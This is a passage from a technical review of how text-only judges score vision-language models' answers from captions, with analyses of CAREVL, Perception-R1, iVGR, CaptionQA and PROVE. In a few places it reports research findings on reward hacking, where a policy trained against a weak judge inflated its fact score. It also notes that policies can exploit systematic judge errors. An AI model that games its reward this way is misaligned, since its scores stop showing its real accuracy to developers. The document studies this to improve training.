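The same paper argues that judges trained only on text or image preferences don't transfer to video. Part of the evidence is weaker than it looks, because judges that compare two answers had to vote eight times on each pair, and a four–four split counted as an error. Random guessing would therefore score about 36%, not the 50% that the paper gives as the chance level. Flex-Judge, trained on text preferences, scored 37.3%, which suggests that it learned nothing useful for this test. But R1-Reward and LLaVA-Critic-R1, which the paper treats as failures of transfer from images, scored 49.8% and 47.9%, well above chance. VideoDRM scores each answer separately and so isn't penalized for split votes, which makes its narrow lead over GPT-5.2, 63.8% to 62.9%, an unfair comparison too. Adding image preferences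 to VideoDRM's training also raised its accuracy on long videos from 51.7% to 62.2%, which suggests that some of what a judge learns from still images carries over to video.

Later work has used LLaVA-Hound's data for other purposes. *SpatialStack* (2026) used about 38,000 LLaVA-Hound examples, 18% of its training mixture, to preserve a model's general ability to follow instructions while training it in spatial reasoning on the rest of the data.

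## Text reward models as filters for preference data, and lists of visual facts as rewards

LLaVA-Hound used a text-only judge to decide which answers about a video were acceptable. Two methods from 2025 leave less to such judges. CAREVL uses text reward models to compare answers about an image, but treats their choice as reliable only if GPT-4o, which sees the image, picks the same answer. In Perception-R1, a language model only checks whether an answer mentions each fact on a short list.

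### Five text reward models and GPT-4o

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *From Captions to Rewards (CAREVL)*, set out to train a vision-language judge that compares two answers about an image and explains its choice. A common method is to train the judge on a stronger model's verdicts on many pairs of answers, but the judge then also learns the stronger model's mistakes. Dai and colleagues used text reward models to identify the verdicts most likely to be wrong.

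The researchers collected about 75,000 images with questions and generated answers with five vision-language models. Given an image and a pair of answers, GPT-4o chose the better answer and explained why. Qwen2-VL-72B, an open vision-language model, captioned the image. Five text reward models with 8 to 70 billion parameters then each chose an answer based on the caption. A pair counted as high-confidence if at least four of them chose the same answer as GPT-4o. The researchers fine-tuned their judge on 60,000 high-confidence pairs and kept 15,000 others for DPO.

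If those numbers reflect how the filter sorted the pairs, 80% passed. If the five models voted at random, at least four would agree on 37.5% of pairs, and GPT-4o would side with the majority on half of those, so only 19% would pass. The votes therefore contain information, but some of the agreement could come from a shared preference for clear or thorough answers, regardless of the image.

The five votes are also not independent. All the models read the same caption, three belong to the Skywork-Reward family, and two of those three are versions of the same 27-billion-parameter model. If the caption calls the dog at the market stall a cat, all five may well vote for the wrong answer, and only GPT-4o can keep the pair out of the fine-tuning data.

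### When the text models overrule GPT-4o

For the DPO data, by contrast, Dai and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's verdict with the text models' if at least four of the five text models disagreed with it. If the text models split three to two, the researchers kept GPT-4o's verdict as the label.

Suppose the caption omits the price shown on a sign in the image, and the two answers are "They cost 2.50" and "The apples cost 3.50 a kilo, and there are plenty left". GPT-4o can read the sign and choose the short answer, but if four text models prefer the fuller answer, they would reverse the label. The paper doesn't report how many labels changed this way or how often the change was correct.

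The fine-tuned judge then wrote ten judgments of each pair. Llama-3.3-70B, another text-only judge, read the caption, question, answers and label, and scored each judgment out of 100, with 25 points each for relevance, factual accuracy, logic and clarity. The highest-scoring judgment that matched the label became the preferred example for DPO. All the others became rejected examples, including any that reached the right verdict but scored lower. A judgment that correctly cited a detail missing from the caption could therefore be rejected.

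### What the text models added

The complete method raised the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B on VL-RewardBench from 28.3% to 67.8%, slightly above GPT-4o's 65.8%. Dai and colleagues then removed one part after another.

| Version | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 74.2 | 66.3 | 56.3 | 67.8 |
| DPO with randomly chosen wrong judgments as rejected examples | 54.2 | 55.1 | 56.0 | 54.9 |
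| No DPO | 56.1 | 49.8 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| No DPO and no text reward models | 48.7 | 46.5 | 55.3 | 49.8 |

Without the text reward models, overall accuracy fell from 54.3% to 49.8%. The drop was largest on general questions, and accuracy on reasoning questions didn't fall.

The researchers explain that a short caption limits the reasoning that the text models can check, and therefore few reasoning pairs reach high confidence. This is plausible, but they don't report how many reasoning pairs passed the filter. They also suggest that a stronger base model might help, but the complete method improved reasoning by only 4 to 5 points with each of the three they tried.

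The largest gain, 12.9 points, came from how the researchers chose rejected examples for DPO. The text-only scorer accounts for only part of that gain, because this version also had more rejected examples. In a separate test, rejecting every wrong judgment but none of the correct ones was enough to improve results markedly.

The benefit of filtering over copying a stronger model also depends on the benchmark. LLaVA-Critic is a judge trained on a stronger model's verdicts without this kind of filter. With the same base model, CAREVL beat it by 67.4% to 47.4% on VL-RewardBench, averaged over the three categories. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, another test of judges, the two were almost equal, at 0.690 and 0.689 with ties excluded and 0.549 and 0.556 with ties included. However, CAREVL used less training data, 75,000 examples compared with 113,000.

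### From correct solutions to lists of visual facts

CAREVL's text models have to compare whole answers using a caption that may lack the deciding detail. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-R1*, give their text-only judge a narrower task and use its output to train a policy. (An unrelated paper from April 2025 has the same name.)

The researchers wanted to correct a weakness of reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. When a policy misreads a diagram but still guesses correctly, training reinforces the misreading. They examined solutions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 50 geometry problems. Answer-only training raised the number of correct answers from 30 to 38, but the number of correct readings of the diagram rose only from 22 to 24. After training, 15 of the 38 correct answers involved a misreading.

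To reward accurate reading of images, Xiao and colleagues first had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve 2,101 geometry problems with diagrams from the Geometry3K dataset, and kept the solutions with correct answers. Qwen2.5-32B, a text-only language model, then listed the facts in each solution that came from the diagram rather than the problem text, such as "GE = 10" for the length of a segment. This produced 1,442 training examples.

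The lists are question-conditioned descriptions with an extra safeguard, because a solution that misreads the diagram will often reach a wrong answer and be discarded. The researchers checked 100 examples by hand and found minor errors in four. Of the 99 listed facts they classified, 81 could come only from the diagram, ten required some reasoning, and eight repeated the problem text.

During training, Qwen2.5-32B reads the list of visual facts and the policy's solution, then marks each fact as present (1) or absent (0) in the solution. This avoids the choice between a strict and a lenient rule, because the judge does not have to check whether the solution's other claims are true.

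### How the facts enter the reward

The fact score, f, is the number of listed facts that the judge finds divided by the number on the list. The full reward is

r = 0.1 · format + 0.9 · accuracy + 0.7 · f + p.

Format is 1 if the policy separates its reasoning from its answer in the required way, and accuracy is 1 if the final answer is correct. The last term, p, penalizes repeated phrases. Without that penalty, a correctly formatted solution with the right answer and none of the facts earns 1.0, while one with a wrong answer and all the facts earns 0.8. The policy therefore can't increase its reward by reciting facts at the expense of a correct answer.

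The facts matter most when the final answers are all right or all wrong. Training uses GRPO, which divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If the rewards in a group differ only in the fact score, its weight γ cancels out:

(γf − mean(γf)) / std(γf) = (f − mean(f)) / std(f)

Xiao and colleagues give this as the reason changing the weight made little difference. The policy's average over eight benchmarks stayed between 52.5 and 53.0 for weights from 0.1 to 0.9.

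### Which parts of Perception-R1 help

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 47.4 |
| Reward for the final answer | 50.6 |
| Final answer and repetition penalty | 51.7 |
| Final answer and visual facts | 51.6 |
| Final answer, visual facts and repetition penalty | 53.0 |
| Vision-language judge in place of the list | 51.0 |

More than half of the total gain comes from rewarding final answers on the same 1,442 problems. Rewarding the facts as well adds about 1 point without the repetition penalty and 1.4 points with it. On the 50 hand-checked problems, the fully trained policy read the diagram better than the untrained model on ten and worse on two. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The method also beat answer-only training by 2.1 points on a different set of 16,800 problems, mainly about icons and charts.

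The penalty is there because rewarding facts made the policy repeat itself more. One likely reason is that a longer solution has more chances to mention a listed fact, and the fact score doesn't penalize length.

A weak judge caused more serious problems, which suggests that even checking whether a fact is present takes a capable language model. When Qwen2.5-7B did the checking, the fact score rose quickly and levelled off early, which the researchers interpret as reward hacking. The resulting policy did worse than the untrained model on two maths benchmarks, scoring 46.1 instead of 47.4 on MathVerse and 24.2 instead of 25.1 on MathVision.

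Xiao and colleagues also report reward hacking with a judge that saw the image. Qwen2.5-VL-32B rated how well a solution matched the diagram on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores levelled off after about 100 training steps, and from then on the policy's accuracy during training was lower than with the list. This judge had no list and gave one overall rating, and the paper doesn't test a judge with both the image and the list, so the result doesn't show that access to the image harms a judge.

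To test the effect of judging errors, the researchers reversed some of the text-only judge's marks at random. The average fell to about 52 with 10% reversed and 51.5 with 20%. They emphasise that both averages are higher than the 50.6 from answer-only training. But training with the repetition penalty and no facts reached 51.7, so errors in a fifth of the marks seem to cancel the benefit of the facts. Systematic errors could be more harmful than random ones, because the policy can learn to exploit them.

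Text-only judging also made each training step 44% longer, adding 47.5 seconds for a total of 154.3 seconds.

### False claims that cost nothing

The fact score rewards a solution for covering the listed facts but doesn't fall when the solution adds a false claim. The judge's prompt limits it to checking whether a fact is present, not "its correctness or relevance". If the list for the market stall contains "four crates" and "the sign reads 2.50", an answer that mentions both and also describes a parrot that isn't in the image gets the full fact score. An answer that gives the price as 2.50 in one sentence and 3.50 in another might also get it.

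The accuracy term provides some protection, since a false claim about a diagram often leads to a wrong answer. But the hand check found 15 problems that were misread and still answered correctly, and a solution that the paper presents as a success has a similar fault. In that problem, a line from point L touches a circle at K, and the policy has to find the radius, MK. It correctly takes the distance ML to be 10 more than the radius, but justifies this by claiming that ML = MK + KL, which is impossible because the three points form a triangle. The final answer is correct, and the false statement wouldn't have lowered the policy's reward in training.

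### Comparing a solution with a stored one

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *iVGR*, use a text-only judge that does mark down added claims. They found that two models that had learned to give box coordinates for objects while reasoning scored about 1 point higher on average when they reasoned in ordinary text without coordinates. The researchers therefore wanted a policy to learn from the boxes in training without having to write them afterwards.

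For each question, the policy writes five solutions with boxes and five without. A solution with boxes can serve as a reference if its final answer is correct and its boxes overlap well enough with annotated ones. The system stores the one with the best boxes and replaces it if a better one appears. Qwen2.5-72B then compares each solution without boxes to the stored one and gives a consistency score:

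- 1.0 if both describe the same image content
- 0.7 if the new solution either omits details or adds some
- 0.3 if it does both
- 0 if it contradicts the stored solution.

This score is added to the rewards for format and a correct answer, each worth up to 1. The judge's prompt instructs it to assume that the stored solution describes the image correctly. The box check partly supports this assumption, but it only confirms where the policy looked. If a stored solution misread the price sign but reached the right answer, a new solution with the correct price would score 0 for consistency.

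The measured benefit is small. Training on both kinds of solution without the consistency score gave an average of 71.0 on five benchmarks. Adding the score raised this to 71.5, and storing the best reference from earlier steps raised it to 72.4. Smaller judges gave 71.7 (32 billion parameters) and 71.5 (14 billion). When Zhang and colleagues deliberately used references whose boxes barely overlapped with the annotated ones, the average was still 71.5. Some of the benefit may therefore come from comparison with a solution that has the correct answer, even if its boxes are inaccurate.

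### Checklists written for each image

Perception-R1's lists are a simple form of rubric, a checklist whose items a judge marks separately. *AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds such checklists without a stronger model. It samples several solutions from the policy, keeps those with the correct answer and has a language model list the steps that recur. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, then marks which steps appear in a new solution, without processing the image. About a third of the 38,870 training problems ended up without a checklist. As with the model-written references in *VCap*, a mistake that the policy makes every time can end up in the checklist.

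*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds items for false claims. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about seven items for each of 50,248 images, using the image, its question and the reference answer. Most items reward a fact, a reasoning step or compliance with the instructions, and the more important ones carry more weight. "Pitfall" items describe likely hallucinations or reasoning errors. An answer that makes one of these errors loses its credit for the other items and for the final answer. The judge receives the answer and the text of each item, but not the image.

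The table shows how the published scoring rules would score invented answers about the market stall. The Perception-R1 list and the iVGR reference both contain "four crates" and "the sign reads 2.50". The V-Rubrics checklist gives these two facts equal weight and has one pitfall item, "does not call the animal a cat".

| Answer | Perception-R1 fact score | iVGR consistency score | V-Rubrics item score |
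|---|---|---|---|
| Four crates; the sign reads 2.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus a sleeping dog (true) | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| The same, plus a sleeping cat (false) | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| The same, plus a parrot (false) | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Four crates; the sign reads 3.50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The iVGR score discourages mentioning the real dog as well as invented details, so it may teach a policy to leave out true details. V-Rubrics can tell the dog from the cat because Gemini listed that mistake as a pitfall, but it misses the parrot. Because of its veto, one wrongly marked pitfall also removes all the credit for a correct answer. Tian and colleagues report better results than with answer-only rewards on the same examples, with the largest gains on knowledge questions and visually grounded reasoning. That comparison tests the whole method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the pitfall items.

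Some rubric items need no facts about the image. In *Genesis* (2026), for example, the language model Qwen3-32B checks whether neighbouring reasoning steps contradict each other or are circular. Items about the image are harder to write for a text-only judge, because each one has to state the fact it tests. *RuCL* (2026) gives its judge the image as well as the correct answer, so an item can require a correct reading of the diagram without stating what the diagram shows.

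## What information the description leaves out

A short proof shows that replacing an image with a description of it cannot raise the accuracy of the best possible judge. Several benchmarks have measured how much real descriptions lose.

### Why a description cannot beat the image it came from

Let p be the probability that an answer is right, given everything the judge has read. The judge is most accurate if it calls the answer right when p is above 1/2 and wrong when p is below it. Its verdict is then correct with probability max(p, 1 − p). The average of this probability over many cases, E[max(p, 1 − p)], is the highest accuracy any judge can reach with the same evidence.

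Write p_x for the probability given the image x, and p_d for the probability given only the description d. (Even p_x can lie between 0 and 1, because a blurred price sign leaves some doubt for a judge that sees it.) If the describer used nothing but x and q, then d adds nothing for a judge that already has x. So p_d is the average of p_x over all the images that could lie behind the description:

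p_d = E[p_x | d]

Neither p_x nor 1 − p_x can be greater than max(p_x, 1 − p_x). Averaging over the images that share a description therefore gives

max(p_d, 1 − p_d) ≤ E[max(p_x, 1 − p_x) | d]

and averaging over all descriptions completes the proof. The same result follows without symbols. A judge with the image could write the description itself and then ignore the image, so it can always do at least as well as a judge that has only the description.

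A description can omit almost everything in an image and still lose nothing that matters for a particular question, as long as all the images that share the description call for the same verdict. *What Makes for Good Image Captions?* (2024) treats a good caption as one that is sufficient, not redundant, and still readable by people.

The proof doesn't apply if the describer knows something that the image doesn't show. For example, an annotator who had bought apples at the market stall could add that the price was per kilo, and a judge that read this note could score answers more accurately than any judge that had only the photo.

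### Three puppies or five

For example, suppose a photo is equally likely to show three puppies or five. The describer captions it "puppies on grass" and the policy answers "there are three" in both cases. A judge that sees the photo can be right every time, because the probability that the answer is correct given the photo, p_x, is either 1 or 0. Given only the caption, that probability, p_d, is 1/2, so a judge that reads only the caption has 50% accuracy whatever rule it follows.

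If the describer includes the correct number in a fraction c of its captions, the best possible accuracy rises to c + (1 − c)/2. For example, if 60% of captions include the correct number, the best possible accuracy is 80%.

A text-only judge can look better than it is because the policy bases its answers on the photo and may be right even when the judge can't check them. If the policy counts puppies correctly 80% of the time, a judge that approves every count is also right 80% of the time, but its scores are useless for training because they don't distinguish correct counts from wrong ones.

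### How a judge without the image can still win

The proof compares the best possible judges, but real judges fall short of that. Suppose a judge that sees the puppies misjudges 30% of the counts, so its accuracy is 70% instead of the possible 100%. A text-only judge that makes full use of the captions above reaches 80%, because the describer counted the puppies more accurately than the first judge did.

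Vision-language models often say an object is in an image when it isn't. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested six of them on generated images in which the object asked about had been replaced with a different one. The correct answer was always "no", but the models said "yes" in 27% (Qwen3-VL-4B) to 63% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) of cases. A judge that made this error as often would confirm many claims about objects that aren't there.

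A model can do better with its own caption than with the image. In *Caption This, Reason That* (2025), models described an image and then answered from their description alone. Accuracy rose by an average of 18.31% on tasks about location and 3.54% on tasks about object categories. The improvement was smaller when models were given both the image and the caption. The caption can only have contained what the model had already extracted from the image, so the gain must have come from reasoning more effectively over words than over visual tokens.

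In the blog post *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions. InternVL3.5-30B-A3B scored 45.3% with the images, while the ratios in the post imply scores of about 48% with no image and 57% with a caption by another model. The images seem to have interfered with its answers. By contrast, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 56% with the images, 53% with captions and 44% with neither.

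In *VCap*'s reward experiments, a judge given only a reference caption trained a better policy than a judge given only the image, which is consistent with this explanation. None of this contradicts the proof, which allows that the judge with the image could improve.

### How CaptionQA measures the loss

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the information in an image a caption preserves. A model captioned each image, and a text-only language model, Qwen2.5-72B, answered multiple-choice questions about the image from the caption alone. For comparison, the model that wrote the caption answered the same questions from the image.

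The benchmark has 33,027 questions about 657 images, about 50 per image, in four domains: natural photos, documents, e-commerce pages and "embodied AI" scenes, which show what a robot or a person wearing a camera might see. For each domain, the researchers listed the kinds of information an application might need, such as the material of a product or the headers of a table. They used GPT-5, GPT-4o and o4-mini to write questions about each kind of information from the images, whereas the questions in LLaVA-Bench (COCO) and LLaVA-Hound's tests came from captions.

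Yang and colleagues then removed questions that Qwen2.5-72B could answer without any evidence. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the rest against the images, and people reviewed every question on which the two models disagreed with each other or with the proposed answer. In samples of 50 questions per domain, this last stage raised the share of sound questions from 86–88% to 95–100%.

The reader could also reply that the caption didn't contain the answer, except on yes-or-no questions. This reply earned slightly more than a random guess would on average, for example 0.30 points with four options. When Qwen2.5-72B had no caption, it chose this reply 92.6% of the time, so it rarely made up an answer.

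The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model's captions lost compared with the images.

| Caption writer | Natural | Document | E-commerce | Embodied AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.0 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 15.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 17.0 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 | 16.4 |
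| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 | 32.4 |

The strong proprietary models lost between 9.2 and 16.4 points on average. These figures probably overstate the loss for GPT-5 and Gemini. A question could enter the benchmark without human review only if both models answered it correctly from the image, which helps explain why GPT-5 scored about 98% with images. The comparison also changes which model answers the questions, so some of the loss may come from Qwen2.5-72B misreading captions that contained the answer.

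A developer can't choose a model to write descriptions by its scores on image questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B differed by 1.1 points when they answered from the images, but by 17.2 points with captions. The paper's abstract overstates this gap when it claims that models "nearly identical" on ordinary image questions differ by up to 32% in how useful their captions are. The 32-point difference is between GPT-5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which were about 9 points apart when they answered from the images.

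### Positions, materials and small print

Captions lose the most information about positions and physical details. The table shows approximate scores from captions, averaged over models, for some of the narrower kinds of information that Yang and colleagues tested.

| Domain | Information | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Distance between objects | 45% |
| Natural | Orientation | 52% |
| Natural | Relative position | 58% |
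| Natural | Texture and material | 55% |
| Natural | Colour and size | 75% |
| Document | Data points in charts | 55% |
| Document | Chart legends | 58% |
| E-commerce | Brand names | 85% |
| E-commerce | Fine print | 68% |
| Embodied AI | What an object can be used for | 55% |
| Embodied AI | Activity in the scene | 83% |

A caption usually conveys the kind of scene, what people are doing and the brand on a box, but it is much less reliable on how objects relate to each other. One of the hardest questions asked where some figures on a page from a research paper stood relative to their rows, and the reader did not answer it correctly from any model's caption. The reader also got the answer wrong with every caption when asked whether the canopy above a scooter was open or closed.

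Yang and colleagues do not score counts separately, but group them with attributes such as colour. They also do not report scores for the same questions answered from the images, so some of the low scores may reflect harder questions. The category averages are best read as a rough ranking. Yang and colleagues state that these averages cover all 24 models tested, but the minimum scores they list for natural images are too high to include three models whose overall scores in that domain were between 36% and 53%.

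*RAVEN* (2026), a paper on visual memory for robots, gives the example of a captioner that could describe chicken thighs in a fridge as "meat in a refrigerator", so a later search for chicken thighs would fail. *Vision-Free Retrieval* (2025) compared machine-written descriptions of COCO images with the annotated object categories and found a 69% match by exact name. That figure understates how many objects the descriptions covered, because a description that said "sofa" instead of "couch" would not count as a match.

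Extracting the writing separately doesn't fully solve the problem of text in images. *OCRBench v2* (2025) gave OCR output from images to Qwen2.5, a text-only model, which did worse than Qwen2-VL-7B did with the images themselves. Recognising the words is only part of the task, because the benchmark includes questions about where text is and how parts of a page relate.

Some of the loss in CaptionQA comes from wrong answers rather than from replies that the caption lacks the answer. With LLaVA-OneVision's long captions of documents, Qwen2.5-72B answered 52% of the questions correctly, replied that the caption lacked the answer to 33% and got roughly 15% wrong. With GPT-5's captions, the figures were 89%, 3% and 8%. The better captions removed most of the gaps, and the remaining failures were mainly cases in which the caption was wrong or Qwen misinterpreted it. Such errors are harder for a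 judge to notice than a missing fact.

### Longer captions help only up to a point

Yang and colleagues also varied the instruction to the describer. "Write a very short caption" produced captions of about 20 words. "Describe this image in detail" produced more than 300 words and raised accuracy by an average of 33.8 points over the 25 main categories. Asking for a "very long" caption added about 150 more words but raised accuracy by only 0.35 points. A judge that reads short captions therefore misses a lot of information that it could get if one sentence in the describer's prompt were changed.

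The short captions most often left out details. For questions about spatial relations in natural photos, object properties in embodied scenes or the text on products, Qwen2.5-72B replied more than 70% of the time that the short caption didn't contain the answer.

Giving the describer a checklist of everything it might mention lowered accuracy in 23 of the 25 categories compared with the long captions. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.8 points across all 25, even though the captions grew to about 650 words. The describers tended to fill in the checklist with brief, formulaic phrases instead of real detail.

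None of the four instructions changed with the question, so the experiment doesn't measure how much information is lost when a description is written for a specific question. That loss could be much smaller for the fact the user asked about. But a judge also has to check the answer's other claims, and a description written without the answer can't be tailored to them.

### Why Prabhu and colleagues distrust short contexts

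*Trust but Verify* (Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this problem. Asked how many puppies are in an image, a model answers, "There are four labradoodle puppies". The judge reads the caption "four puppies placed on a light blue rug", which confirms the number but doesn't give the breed, so it can't tell whether "labradoodle" is a hallucination or a correct observation.

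The researchers argue that several benchmarks give their text-only judges context that is "completely insufficient" for detecting hallucinations. In one of their examples, from MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 penalised a correct answer for including details that the reference text lacked.

As a remedy, the PROVE benchmark starts with much fuller text. It uses DOCCI, a collection of photos whose human-written captions average 136 words and went through three stages of annotation. A language model breaks each caption into small facts about objects, their attributes and their relations, such as "puppies, four" or "puppies, on, rug". These facts form a scene graph, a network whose points are objects and whose links are relations.

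GPT-4o then writes questions and answers from the caption and the graph. For each question, it also writes a short program that looks up the answer in the graph. Prabhu and colleagues discarded a question if its program failed (18.3% of cases) or returned a different answer (9.8%). Further checks for trivial, badly worded, duplicate or unsupported questions removed about half of the rest and left 10,500. Human annotators checked 170 questions produced in the same way and judged 98.2% of the answers correct.

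To score a response, PROVE breaks it into facts too. Helpfulness measures how well these facts cover the reference answer. Truthfulness is the average, over the n facts t in the response, of

max(similarity of t to the closest fact in the caption, probability that the image supports t)

where a separate model that sees the image estimates the second number. Suppose the facts "puppies" and "four" match the caption with a similarity of 1, "labradoodle" has a similarity of 0.4 to its closest match, and the image model gives it a probability of 0.9. The truthfulness score is then (1 + 1 + 0.9)/3 = 0.97. From the caption alone, it would be 0.80. PROVE is thus a mixed form of the pipeline, and Prabhu and colleagues added the image check because no caption can capture every aspect of an image.

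The remedy works better for helpfulness than for truthfulness. Across responses from four models to the 170 questions, the correlation with human ratings was 0.81 for helpfulness but only 0.45 for truthfulness, probably because similarity measures whether two phrases have related meanings, not whether they agree. "Three puppies" and "four puppies" are very similar, so a wrong count could still score well. The image model can't correct such a mistake, because the score takes the higher of the two numbers. Richer text has not solved the problem PROVE set out to solve, though the helpfulness score is a good check on whether a response answers the question.

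Prabhu and colleagues also gave the full human caption to a text-only model, Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 82.8 for helpfulness and 85.6 for truthfulness, compared with 76.5 and 80.9 for GPT-4o, the best overall of the models that saw the images. The questions and reference answers came from the same captions, so this doesn't mean the captions contained as much information as the images.

### When a caption does as well as the image

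Fu and colleagues found a much smaller loss from replacing images with captions than CaptionQA did. They ran eight open vision-language models on nine existing benchmarks, once with each image and once with a caption by InternVL3-14B instead. In about a third of the 72 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did at least as well with the caption.

Captions can sometimes stand in for images partly because some benchmark questions hardly need the image. On MMMU, the models averaged 46.5% with the image and 42.7% without it, so a caption had little information to replace. Fu and colleagues cite MMStar, an earlier audit that found about half the questions in six widely used benchmarks could be answered without the image. CaptionQA removed such questions.

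In other cases, models scored about the same with the caption as with the image because they did poorly with both. Average accuracy with images was about 7% on two of the nine benchmarks and 5.5% on a third, RealWorldQA. The RealWorldQA figure is suspiciously low, because the post's sample question from that benchmark asks which of three objects is the smallest, and a random guess would be right a third of the time.

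The captions were also longer than the post's phrase "short text caption" suggests. The one printed in full has several detailed paragraphs, closer in length to CaptionQA's 300-word captions than to its 20-word ones. But it misdescribes a small yellow cube, partly hidden behind another object, saying that it "appears cylindrical or rounded". Asked about the object's shape, the model answered correctly from the image but said "a cylinder" when given the caption instead.

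But the result isn't only an artefact, because Fu and colleagues also found captions and images to be nearly interchangeable on CountBench, where the questions clearly depended on the photo. CountBench asks how many objects of some kind are in a photo, and accuracy was 78.6% with the image and 9.5% without it. If a photo shows several headsets and little else, the describer is likely to count them. Captions led to a greater loss on CLEVR, which uses artificial scenes of several simple shapes and often asks how the shapes relate to each other.

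The results of replacing images with captions also depend on the questions. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) gave captions written by vision-language models with 32 and 72 billion parameters to a text-only reasoning model, which answered more than 75% of the questions in a reasoning dataset correctly. Captions evidently contain much of what such questions require, but without a score for answers based on the images, this result doesn't show how much information the captions leave out.

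*Read Before You Use* (2026) tested this more directly with 245 stored images that each contained enough information to answer a question. When captions by GPT-4o-mini replaced the images, only 60.8% of the items still contained enough information. With captions by Qwen3-VL-4B, 67.3% did. In one case, the captions did not mention that some dates on a whiteboard were crossed out, and in another they omitted the seeds a player was holding in a game.

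These results are compatible, because questions in the existing benchmarks are often about the main content of an image, whereas CaptionQA tests 50 details of each image. Judging a long answer is more like CaptionQA because it also requires many details. If a caption has a 90% chance of including any given detail, and the details are independent, it has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of including all ten details needed to check an answer with ten claims.

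## Which wrong scores go unnoticed, and what training does with them

Suppose the price sign at the market stall reads 2.50, but the describer writes, "Crates of apples at a market stall. A small sign reads 3.50. A dog sleeps under the table." A text-only judge that relies on this description can go wrong in four ways. The last column of the table shows what a developer would find in training logs that hold the question, description, answer and score but not the image.

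| Claim in the answer | Truth | The judge's mistake | What the logs show |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are four crates." | true | rejects it because the description gives no number | a claim that the description doesn't mention |
| "A bicycle leans against the stall." | false | accepts it because nothing contradicts it | a claim that the description doesn't mention |
| "The apples cost 3.50." | false | accepts it because the description has the same mistake | an answer that matches the description |
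| "The apples cost 2.50." | true | rejects it because the description is wrong | a contradiction that looks like a hallucination |

A strict judge counts any claim the description doesn't mention as wrong, so it rejects the claim about the four crates, while a lenient judge accepts such claims, including the one about the bicycle. Both judges score the claim about the price incorrectly.

The developer can't confirm any of these mistakes from the logs alone. Counting the claims that the description doesn't mention shows how often the judge had no evidence, but not which of those claims are true. A wrongly rejected price may leave a clue. If six sampled answers all give 2.50 and the description gives 3.50, the description is worth checking, although the same policy produced all six answers and may have misread the sign each time. When the answer and the description contain the same mistake,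 the log looks like that of a correct score, so the developer has no reason to open the photo.

### A worked case with 100 claims

The number of claims the judge gets wrong depends heavily on its rule for claims the description doesn't cover. For example, a policy's answers might contain 100 claims, 80 true and 20 false. If the description covers 60% of each group, it covers 48 true claims and 12 false ones, leaving out 32 true claims and 8 false ones.

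The description is also wrong on 5% of what it covers, so it contradicts 2.4 of the true claims. If we assume that its mistakes about false claims always favour the answer, it supports 0.6 of those.

| Unmentioned claims | Mistakes shared by describer and policy | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | False share of accepted claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| count as wrong | few | 34.4 | 0.6 | 1.3% |
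| stand | few | 2.4 | 8.6 | 10.0% |
| count as wrong | half | 34.4 | 6 | 11.6% |
| stand | half | 2.4 | 14 | 15.3% |

In the last two rows, the describer makes the same mistake as the policy on half of the 12 false claims that the description covers.

When shared mistakes are few, the strict judge accepts almost no false claims, but 64% of the claims it rejects are true. More shared mistakes raise the false share of the claims it accepts about ninefold, to slightly above the lenient judge's share when such mistakes are few. The strict rule doesn't catch these false claims because the description mentions them and appears to confirm them.

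### How often a describer makes the policy's mistakes

An error rate of 5% would be optimistic if an older model wrote the descriptions. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO photos in detail. Of the objects it named, counted once per caption, 26.4% were not in the photo according to the annotations. On the AMBER benchmark, the figure was 12.0%. Newer models make fewer such errors, and *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) found that recent ones detected objects accurately in most cases. But a description also has to get numbers, positions and any text in the image right, and *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) lists object counting among the weaknesses current models share.

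On some images, models can share more than half of their mistakes. For *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a third leg to a bird or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the legs or stripes. All five had counted correctly in a preliminary check on unaltered images. On the altered images, average accuracy was 17%, and about 76% of the answers gave the correct number for the usual version.

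Suppose a describer and a policy each give the usual number for 76% of such images, independently of each other. They would both make this mistake on 58% of the images, and the describer would make it on 76% of the images where the policy did. Vo and colleagues chose these images to provoke the error and tested models from early 2025, so the rate for ordinary photos should be much lower. But the cause they propose, prior knowledge that overrides what is in the picture, could affect a describer and a policy from different developers in the same way.

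Two models can find the same images difficult without making the same mistakes. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) found that models got many of the same questions wrong but rarely chose the same wrong answer. If the policy counts five crates and the describer counts six, the judge rejects the policy's wrong count, but it would also have rejected the correct count of four. Shared mistakes are therefore most likely when one wrong answer is far more plausible than the others, as when an image shows a bird with an unusual number of legs and both models answer two.

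### What the policy learns from each rule

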